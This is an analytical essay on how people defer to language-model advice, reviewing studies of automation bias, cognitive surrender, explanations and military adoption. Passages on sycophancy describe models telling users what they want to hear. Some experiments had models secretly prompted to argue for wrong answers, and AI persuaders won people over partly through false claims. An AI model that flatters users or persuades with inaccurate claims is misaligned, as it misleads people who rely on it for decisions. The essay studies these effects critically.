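# Keeping independent judgement and accountability when AI systems give the answers

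## What do independent judgement and accountability require when a language system gives the answer?

A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers a question by generating a likely continuation of it. Office workers, analysts and military staffs now use these models as decision-support systems, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Decision-support software is decades older than language models, and much of it still doesn't use them. Language models added the ability to answer nearly any question in finished prose, in the tone of a competent colleague. The person who signs is still formally responsible for the decision, but whether they also made it depends on how the answer came about and what they could check before signing.

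### How a language model produces an answer

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, usually by a weighted draw that favours the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. For a question q and an answer made of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

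$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i \mid q, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

No term in that product represents whether the answer is true, and training favours true answers only indirectly. First, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights, often billions of them, so that the model assigns high probability to text people actually wrote. Developers then adjust the weights again to favour answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Engineering manuals contain more correct statements about bridges than incorrect ones, and raters mark down the mistakes they notice, so a good model is right much of the time. But where the training text contained little on a subject, the model can still produce a likely-looking fabrication, usually called a hallucination, such as a load limit with the right units and a plausible number.

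This is why assured wording is weak evidence. A human engineer who is unsure tends to hedge, or offers to ring back, and the listener learns something from that. A model's tone is part of the generated text and follows the style that training rewarded. How far a confident tone should move a reader comes down to one ratio:

$$\text{odds after hearing the tone}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{assured}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{assured}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

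Suppose 80 per cent of a system's answers are right, and that 95 per cent of its right answers and 90 per cent of its wrong ones sound assured (the figures are invented). An assured tone then raises the chance that an answer is right from 80 per cent to just under 81. Tone would be informative if wrong answers sounded noticeably more hesitant, but someone has to test a given system to find out whether they do. Without such a test, users have little basis for calibration, which means matching their confidence in a source to how often it is right.

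In *From aye, aye to AI*, the retired Australian air marshal John Harvey also faults language models for offering no provenance, meaning a record of where a claim came from and what people or software have done to it since. With military doctrine, by contrast, an officer can trace a line to its authors, the body that approved it and the date of its last revision. Harvey adds that the step-by-step reasoning some models print is better read as rationalisation after the fact. He overstates the lack of provenance for systems that search a document store before answering and link to the passages they found, since a user can open those passages. But his objection holds for how the system weighed each passage against everything else, which the links don't show.

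### From the alarm to the finished report

Older aids returned much less than a language system does. A cockpit warning sounds or stays silent, and an image classifier labels a shape "tank". The operator brings the question, knows the context and works out what to do next. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, separates the two kinds of system by what people can verify. An operator may doubt a classifier's label in the moment, but somebody can in principle confirm later what the vehicle was, and engineers can retrain the classifier if it was wrong. With a generated plan or an estimate of enemy intent, nobody can know in advance whether it is true. People may still dispute it afterwards, because the best available plan can fail and a plan that worked may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff borrows from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King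 a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which have none that more data could settle.

A language system also takes over much of the work before and after the answer. In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), a US Air Force officer, finds a use for language models at nearly every step of the American joint planning process. A model can summarise the guidance from higher headquarters and extract the tasks in it, generate courses of action, simulate the enemy's response, build the matrix that compares the options, draft the annexes to the order and write situation reports during the operation. Together, these uses cover the framing of the problem, the reasons for the choice and the document that records it. An officer who reviews only the last product may be checking the model's text against other text from the same model.

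Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that a tool his team built for spot reports had cut one reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). The time saved may well go to coordinating the response on the ground, as Hetrick says, but the faster process may also give the writer less time to notice inconsistencies.

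This labour is central to Harvey's argument. Commanders have to interpret doctrine, and working out a decision from it makes the decision their own. If a system gives them a ready-made yes or no, they skip that effort and end up approving something they never had to understand. Harvey does not think this problem is inherent in the technology, and Perry is also hopeful about it. An assistant can point out assumptions, set out alternatives, or play devil's advocate in a planning group where rank suppresses dissent. Whether a staff gets this kind of help depends a good deal on what it asks for, and a staff in a hurry will mostly ask for the answer.

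### Approving a decision and judging it

People exercise independent judgement when they can reach, defend and revise a conclusion for their own reasons, including when the system disagrees. They can still use tools. A staff officer who needs to know whether a bridge will carry a convoy looks up the limit that engineers gave it rather than calculating the stresses herself. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means handing a limited mental task to a tool while staying in charge of the conclusion. The researchers Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. The two can look identical to an observer until somebody asks the officer where the figure came from, whether it predates last spring's flood, and what would change her mind.

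Mental resilience is the capacity to keep exercising independent judgement when a machine gives confident advice, when people are rushed or tired, and when the system is unavailable. Defence writers tend to call this "cognitive resilience" and use the term loosely. Delaporte (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, applies it to training in which forces learn both to use AI and to operate without it, much as armies kept teaching map and compass after GPS arrived. Such training is sensible, but it doesn't show a commander whether a unit is resilient. No standard measure of resilience appears to exist. An evaluator could, for example, measure accuracy with the system switched off or the share of planted errors that tired staff catch, but a unit might do well on one and badly on the other.

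Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. Law and regulation attach much of this duty to a post, so it applies whether or not the holder understood the advice. Someone can therefore have the formal authority to approve a decision without the practical ability to judge it. An organisation can grant the authority with a signature block or a button, but judging requires evidence from outside the system, the knowledge to read that evidence, enough time, and the standing to refuse. Perry asks whether commanders keep the power to "override, audit, and understand" a model's output. These are not equally demanding, since a commander can override an answer without understanding it.

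Official assurances tend to concern human authority over the system. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that all work by the command's AI agents was "safeguarded with a human in the loop", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He also described daily checks by human teams and retraining when they find faults, which go well beyond formal approval. But "a human in the loop" doesn't specify how many errors those teams can find.

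Someone who has the authority without the ability must explain a decision made for reasons that were never theirs, and may take the blame for a failure they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. Responsibility can also be spread so widely that nobody clearly holds it. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that Don Bacon, a Republican congressman from Nebraska, complained at a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

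### Four outcomes of one question

In the bridge example, the officer asks whether the bridge will carry a convoy whose heaviest vehicle weighs 60 tonnes. The system answers yes, gives the limit as 70 tonnes, and supplies a sentence for the movement order. The answer may be right or wrong, and she may follow or reject it.

| | She follows the answer | She rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right: the limit is 70 tonnes | Correct acceptance. The convoy crosses. | False override. The convoy makes a long detour for nothing. |
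| The answer is wrong: 70 tonnes is the limit of another bridge with a similar name, and this one takes 40 | Automation bias, as an error of commission. The heaviest vehicle goes through the deck. | Correct override. She opens the engineers' survey, finds the mix-up and changes the route. |

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right (correct acceptance) and rejecting it when it is wrong (correct override). Automation bias has a second form, the error of omission, which the table does not include. For example, the officer asks about the load, the answer doesn't mention the washed-out approach road, and she never looks because no alert prompts her to. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject algorithmic advice that is right or more reliable than the alternative, and it produces false overrides.

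A remedy for automation bias can easily produce more false overrides. Imagine 100 questions like this one, of which the system gets 90 right. An officer who accepts every answer makes ten bad decisions. A more suspicious colleague catches five of the ten wrong answers but also rejects nine of the 90 right ones, and so makes fourteen. The colleague makes more errors but probably does less harm, since avoiding five collapses matters more than avoiding nine needless detours. How hard to check therefore depends on how serious each kind of error is, as well as on the system's accuracy. Pfaff, following the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because systems that fail more often keep people attentive.

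The table classifies decisions by outcome, but a good outcome doesn't prove good judgement. The officer who accepts every answer is correct to accept 90 times out of 100, yet might be unable to defend any of those decisions. Using the table also requires someone to establish afterwards whether the answer was right. An engineer can do that for a load limit, but whether this crossing was the best choice for the operation is closer to what Kay and King call a mystery. Nobody may ever be able to say which row of the table applies to that choice, and a superior can assess only how well the officer reasoned from the information she had.

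### How many people now work this way

In the US military the number has grown very quickly. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 9 January 2026. One of the strategy's seven lead projects is meant to give all of the department's roughly three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading AI models, on both secret and unclassified networks. They get this access through GenAI.mil, a portal that the department opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and that has since added ChatGPT and Grok. Another project covers AI agents for battle management and decision support.

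The strategy requires new models to reach users within 30 days of public release and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". It also requires metrics for deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but not a count of how often staff catch wrong answers.

Before GenAI.mil launched, about 80,000 people in the Department of War used generative AI. The portal passed one million unique users within two months, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and the department later reported over 1.6 million within six months. Claims about regular use are harder to reconcile. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, spoke of 1.5 million people using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). On 22 September another senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used the portal at least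 once and that about half a million used it almost daily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A day later the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, claimed up to two million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

The number of people who used a portal in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used it, so one of the September figures is wrong, out of date or a count of something else. Mazol's figure is the most useful because it distinguishes people who have tried the portal from those who work with it. On that count, about one in six of the workforce use it daily.

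Much of what they do with it is staff work. ChatGPT's military version supports document-heavy unclassified tasks in planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. A question about a convoy route would fit among these tasks. Mazol said that the frontier models would also go onto the secret and top-secret networks.

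Oversight has grown more slowly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that the shortfall could make it harder to build AI literacy across the armed forces, including the ability to recognise when not to hand a decision to a machine.

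## Why do people accept a fluent answer without checking it?

Checking an answer takes time immediately, while accepting it causes no trouble until it turns out to be wrong. This is as true for careful people as for careless ones. When someone asks a language system a question that would take effort to settle, reading a fluent answer may make them feel they understand the matter, so they become more confident and move on without opening another source. Researchers have good evidence that people follow wrong answers and feel more confident after consulting a system, but they know much less about how much of this fluency causes.

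### The cost of a check

Suppose a system is right with probability p, a wrong answer that gets through causes a loss L, a check exposes an existing error with probability d, and the check costs c. On average, checking pays when

$$(1-p)\,d\,L>c.$$

A supply clerk asks a model how much fuel a convoy needs (the figures here are invented). Checking the answer against the consumption tables takes her ten minutes and catches nine errors in ten. Each error she misses leads to ten hours of rework. If the system is wrong one time in ten, each check saves an average of 54 minutes of rework, so she should check. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, each check saves just over five minutes but takes ten. As long as only time is at stake, she is then right to stop checking, even though the one wrong estimate in a hundred will go into the order.

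Deadlines raise c. Unfamiliarity with the subject lowers d, because a clerk who can't read the tables won't find the mistake in them. She also has only an impression of p, formed from past answers and from how this one reads, so anything that makes the system look more reliable than it is makes checking seem less worthwhile.

People have accepted machine answers without checking them even when the answers were only a few words long. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of heart traces in which clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. Some of the patients then got drugs they didn't need. The effort of checking doesn't fully explain this behaviour. In the 2017 experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants acted on wrong alerts and missed errors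 that the software had not flagged. The researchers expected harder tasks and interruptions to make both mistakes more common, but found no such effect. However, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) summarises other clinical research that does report stronger automation bias under time pressure and in ambiguous cases.

### Fluency and the feeling of having understood

Psychologists have known for decades that people tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true when it is easy to read. Many writers on AI reasonably expect a chatbot's fluent answers to have the same effect, but experimenters rarely test this properly by varying an answer's fluency while keeping its content fixed.

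*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that came fairly close to isolating the effect of fluency. After 420 psychology students answered 30 reasoning questions, the researchers picked one that each student had got right with great confidence (95 per cent on average). Some students then read a single line stating that the other option was correct. The rest chatted for up to five minutes with a language model instructed to argue for that option. The single line persuaded 17 per cent of students, and the conversation persuaded 42 per cent. The conversation also supplied arguments and replies to objections, so fluency accounts for some unknown part of the difference.

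Explanations should help people check an answer, since they provide something to examine. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on high-school graduates who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each participant saw an AI's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

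Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text a model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The other two read explanations that a model had written afterwards, one defending the answer and the other giving arguments for and against it. They define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a participant judged correct.

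| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | False trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| Explanation defending the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

The paper's results only weakly support the claim in its abstract that reasoning traces and explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by four points and of right answers by almost fourteen. The reasoning trace did not change acceptance of wrong answers. False trust was highest in the group that got no explanation. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a four-point difference, and even the seven-point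 advantage of the two-sided explanation needs a larger trial to confirm it.

The study is more persuasive about the feeling of understanding. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them see how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided explanations and 56.5 per cent of the reasoning traces. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations after the answers were given, so they could not have shown how the AI reached them. The feeling also predicted whether participants accepted an answer better than it predicted whether they judged it accurately. When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer as correct 87 per cent of the time, and 56 per cent of their judgements were right. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent of their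 judgements were right.

### Agreement with the user

Language models tend to agree with users and tell them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Training contributes to this because human raters often prefer answers that please them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Cheng and colleagues in which several models gave more sycophantic personal advice than human volunteers did.

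Agreement is good evidence when it comes from someone who reached the conclusion independently. Suppose an officer is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions and asks a colleague who is right on 80 per cent, with each forming a view separately. When the two agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.7\times0.8}{0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2}\approx0.90.$$

If she instead asks an adviser who agrees with whatever she says, the chance stays at 70 per cent, although she may well feel just as reassured. An officer who writes "I think the bridge takes 70 tonnes, is that right?" makes this kind of automatic agreement more likely.

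The problem is worse for people who never find out which answers were correct. Jones and colleagues describe earlier research by Pescetelli and Yeung, who found that people without feedback learn whom to trust partly by noticing which advisers confidently agree with them. This works if the advisers are independent and the person is usually right. But a sycophantic AI system would also earn their trust this way, whether or not it was accurate.

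There is little direct evidence that sycophancy makes people check answers less. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most associated with winning participants over in their study's conversations, but they had not assigned it at random, so it may not have been the cause. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Repeated exposure affected how competent and useful people found the chatbot more than personalisation did. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people rarely adopted a system's moral advice when it came with bad reasons, so at least some users read the reasons.

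### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who admits to not knowing has a motive to look further. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how access to an AI answer affects people's willingness to admit this. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let people decline to answer. They chose details that seldom appear in online text, so the language model they used was nearly always wrong.

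In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could ask it declined 6 per cent. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In a later experiment, access to the AI raised people's confidence from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of questions they answered correctly fell from 28 to 10 per cent. When the researchers displayed the advice automatically, without people asking for it, the share of declined questions still fell from 35 to 1 per cent.

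Paying people ten cents for each correct answer and deducting ten for each wrong one helped a little. In the experiment that reminded people of these stakes before every question, those with AI access declined to answer 8 per cent of questions, compared with 2 per cent when there were no stakes. They also asked for advice less often and got more answers right. People who faced the same stakes without AI declined 41 per cent of questions.

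Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the advice was too bad for the effect to be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The advice was bad, but newer models often got most of these questions right, so participants who were used to newer models had some reason to expect a correct answer. That expectation does less to justify the jump in confidence.

Professionals respond similarly to harder material. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational system. They felt more confident and less burdened when they used the system, even when they had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

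### Three experiments on cognitive surrender

The most detailed test of the sequence is in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, January 2026), a preprint from the Wharton School. It reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the ball costs five.

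Participants worked on the puzzles with access to a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could consult, ignore or overrule. For each puzzle, hidden prompts made the model give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale either way.

In Study 1, run in a university laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant. Those working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0 per cent when it was right, 25 points more than those working alone, and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, 14 points fewer (15 in the abstract). They opened the chat on a little over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Average confidence was 77 per cent with the assistant and 65 per cent without it, although half of the assistant's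 answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

The 80 per cent figure exaggerates the damage, because some of these people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. A wrong assistant lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points over all puzzles, and people consulted it on 52.8 per cent of them. If an unopened chat window had no effect, every 100 consultations of a wrong assistant turned about 27 correct answers into wrong ones (14.3 divided by 0.528). This is still a serious effect, though roughly a third of what the 80 per cent figure suggests.

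Study 2 added time pressure for 228 of its 485 participants, who had 30 seconds for each puzzle. The rest had no limit. In Study 3, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Everyone in both studies could use the assistant on all but one randomly placed puzzle. The table compares the accuracy of participants who consulted it at least twice with everyone's accuracy on the puzzle without it.

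| Condition | Puzzle without assistant (%) | Assistant right (%) | Assistant wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 77.2 | 26.8 |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 84.8 | 40.6 |

Time pressure did not make people noticeably more likely to follow the assistant's wrong answers. They followed 72.3 per cent of them under the time limit and 74.6 per cent without it. But the limit made people less able to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Across the three studies, people who consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer rejected it and found the correct one in 19.7 per cent of cases, but in only 6.2 per cent under time pressure. Correct answers from the assistant helped people most when they were in a hurry, which is also when staff are most likely to ask for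 one.

Financial rewards and feedback made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rejected 42 per cent of wrong answers instead of 20, and followed 92 per cent of right answers instead of 88. Even so, frequent users with a wrong assistant did far worse than people who worked on the puzzle without one. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so their data can't separate the two effects. Marcoccia and colleagues got only modest improvements from money alone, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the feedback.

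People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People were less likely to do so if they scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or on "need for cognition" (the enjoyment of effortful thought). Much of this resistance came from not consulting the assistant. In Study 2, 170 people used it once or never, and its errors barely affected them. But without a time limit they solved 51.5 per cent of the puzzles, while frequent users averaged about 50 per cent across right and wrong assistance combined. Avoiding an assistant that was right half the time therefore gained them almost nothing, and if it had been more accurate, they would have solved far fewer puzzles than frequent users.

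### Surrender, offloading and good sense

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' mathematics, points out that a calculator leaves the reasoning to the student, while a chatbot can take that over as well. Shaw and Nave's distinction between offloading and surrender is therefore sound, but their experiments measure it crudely. When people consulted an assistant that was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following its answer as surrender (73.2 per cent of cases) and rejecting it for the correct answer as offloading (19.7 per cent). In the other 7.1 per cent, people rejected the answer and still got the puzzle wrong. A participant who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, wrongly arrived at ten cents and then saw the assistant agree would count as having surrendered. Someone who rejected the assistant's answer and solved the puzzle unaided would count as having offloaded,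 though it is hard to say what they handed over. The experiments show that people followed wrong answers, but how little they thought first is partly an inference.

Shaw and Nave also say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their own figures support them. With an assistant that is right with probability p, average accuracy in Study 1 would be

$$71.0\,p+31.5\,(1-p),$$

which exceeds the 45.8 per cent of people working alone whenever p is above about 0.36. Even an assistant that was wrong half the time raised average accuracy to 51 per cent. At 95 per cent reliability the average would be 69 per cent, if people treated the better assistant just as they treated this one. The calculation gives every mistake the same weight, however, which makes sense for puzzles but not for bridges.

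The experimental setting limits how far these results generalize. The puzzles are designed to have a tempting wrong answer, and participants risked a few cents at most. Real assistants get such questions wrong far less than half the time, so the experiments overstate how often surrender does harm. Shaw and Nave attribute surrender partly to fluent, confident wording, but they never varied the wording. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they also didn't test whether human-like cues cause surrender. Each participant had only a single session with an unreliable assistant, which can't show how alert people remain after months with one that is nearly always right.

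### What a good record does

Research on older automation suggests that people become less alert when a system is usually right. In a 2017 review of studies of automation bias, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that consistently accurate automation produces more automation-bias errors. Pfaff's warning about highly reliable systems rests on the same idea. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper, clinicians are least likely to catch a mistake by decision-support software when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. In the clerk's calculation, a long run of correct answers makes (1 − p) look too small to justify checking.

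Jones and colleagues ran a recent test with language models. Each student had five conversations with a model about questions they had already answered. In the first four, the model argued either for the correct option every time or for the wrong one every time, giving it a perfect or a terrible record. In the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question the student had answered correctly and confidently. The researchers randomly chose which students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

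Students who received feedback on the model's first four answers accepted its wrong fifth answer 67 per cent of the time if the first four had been right, and 21 per cent if they had been wrong. Without feedback the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. So students did not detect four false answers in a row unless told, even on questions they had felt sure about. Learning that the model had been right four times out of four also made them much more likely to accept its wrong fifth answer (67 per cent, against 38 without feedback), which agrees with Lyell and Coiera's result.

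It was reasonable for those students to expect another correct answer after four. People can still lose trust in a bad system when they get feedback, but without it their trust hardly changes. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the model persuaded students about 90 per cent of the time on questions where they were unsure, whatever its record. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw errors. The model also persuaded more people than human advisers did, 83 per cent of participants against 65 per cent in the last experiment.

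Ordinary work seldom provides such feedback. People mostly ask about things they don't already know, they may not see the outcome for months, and a plan can fail for reasons unrelated to the answer behind it. The clerk hears that a fuel figure was too low if the trucks stop, but people may never notice that they kept more fuel than they needed.

### When the system is trying to persuade

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the assistant gave an answer and a brief reason, then left the participant to decide, whereas Jones and colleagues instructed the model to argue. Deliberate persuasion is a separate problem from passive deference, because somebody has chosen the conclusion in advance and the system argues for it, adapting to each objection. People can encounter this kind of persuasion without having asked for advice.

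In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive current AI systems are. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, released the study in June 2026 and later revised it. In four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic.

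The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary online participants did, 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place narrowed the gap but did not close it.

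The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held its replies to similar lengths and delays. Before that, its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The restriction also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely (R² = 0.89). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well (R² = 0.75), so false claims seem to have added to the effect.

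Participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This matters in ordinary use too, because a long answer to an innocent question may also contain dozens of claims. Each one needs its own check, so a longer answer takes more work to verify, while its length may also make the reader more confident in it.

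The effect extended to charitable donations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by just under 7 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the three opinion experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants were also volunteers discussing their opinions on public policy with strangers, and officers weighing an operational question within their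 own expertise might be harder to persuade. But the fading doesn't help much when the decision soon follows the conversation, as when a commander signs the order the same afternoon.

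## Do soldiers defer to AI advice more than civilians do?

Soldiers might defer to AI advice more or less than the students and online volunteers in these experiments did. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives reasons for expecting either. Officers who must decide quickly may hand more of the decision to a system, especially if they know their own limits better than the system's. But officers study how to make decisions with grave consequences, and they have a personal interest in knowing when equipment they may fight with is wrong.

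In one study, future US Army officers followed an AI's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of about the same age. In another, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence behind it came from an AI system rather than from people. Both results count against the common assumption that soldiers approve a machine's recommendations without question. However, neither study shows that soldiers are good at catching a machine's mistakes, and neither had them talk to a language model.

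### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The comparison rests on an experiment that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had already run on the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia (only city-dwellers in the last two). Each participant looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail.

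Participants began with five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds, they had ten or seven seconds, and something obscured part of the aircraft. A careful participant could still work out the answer in the five easier rounds, but in the harder ones, one of the three features was often completely hidden.

After participants gave their first answer, a supposed teammate recommended an answer, and participants could keep theirs or change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether its advice was right. In about one in nine rounds, participants learned that their team couldn't reach them, and their first answer stood.

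In their puzzle experiments, Shaw and Nave counted people as following a wrong answer even if they would have given it anyway. Recording the first answer avoids this problem here, because a participant who changes a right answer to a wrong one has been swayed by the advice, or has at least had second thoughts after hearing it.

Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias rose and then fell with people's background in AI. People with almost no background tended slightly to reject the algorithm's advice, those with a little were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

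However, the upper end of that curve mostly represents people with a lot of exposure to AI, not experts, and they may not know when it fails. Kahn and colleagues report that only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. Factual knowledge made up a fifth of the index of AI background. The rest measured how much people had heard about AI and how much they had used it or written code.

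### Cadets and civilians given wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's future leaders. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups were about 22 years old on average.

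The main analysis covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check that advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

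The cadets' rate of automation bias appears as both 3.9 and 8.3 per cent because the two figures have different denominators. The 3.9 per cent is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed a wrong answer. The 8.3 per cent is a share of the wrong-advice rounds alone. If the AI was wrong about half the time, then for the cadets

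$$P(\text{followed}\mid\text{advice wrong})=\frac{P(\text{followed and advice wrong})}{P(\text{advice wrong})}\approx\frac{0.039}{0.5}\approx0.078.$$

The same calculation for the civilians gives 18 per cent. The published figures differ slightly because they come from a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, accuracy in practice, AI background and attitudes to AI. The higher pair of figures is the better measure of how often a person follows bad advice.

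The cadets' advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the estimate is based on 20 mistakes. In the model, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 39 per cent of the civilians' odds. The 95 per cent range, calculated from the standard error, is roughly 19 to 81 per cent, so the difference could be anywhere from modest to very large.

### Did both groups really reject correct advice equally often?

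Kahn and colleagues expected the cadets to reject correct advice less often than the civilians did. They concluded instead that the two groups were equally averse to the algorithm, and that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The published counts give reason to doubt both conclusions.

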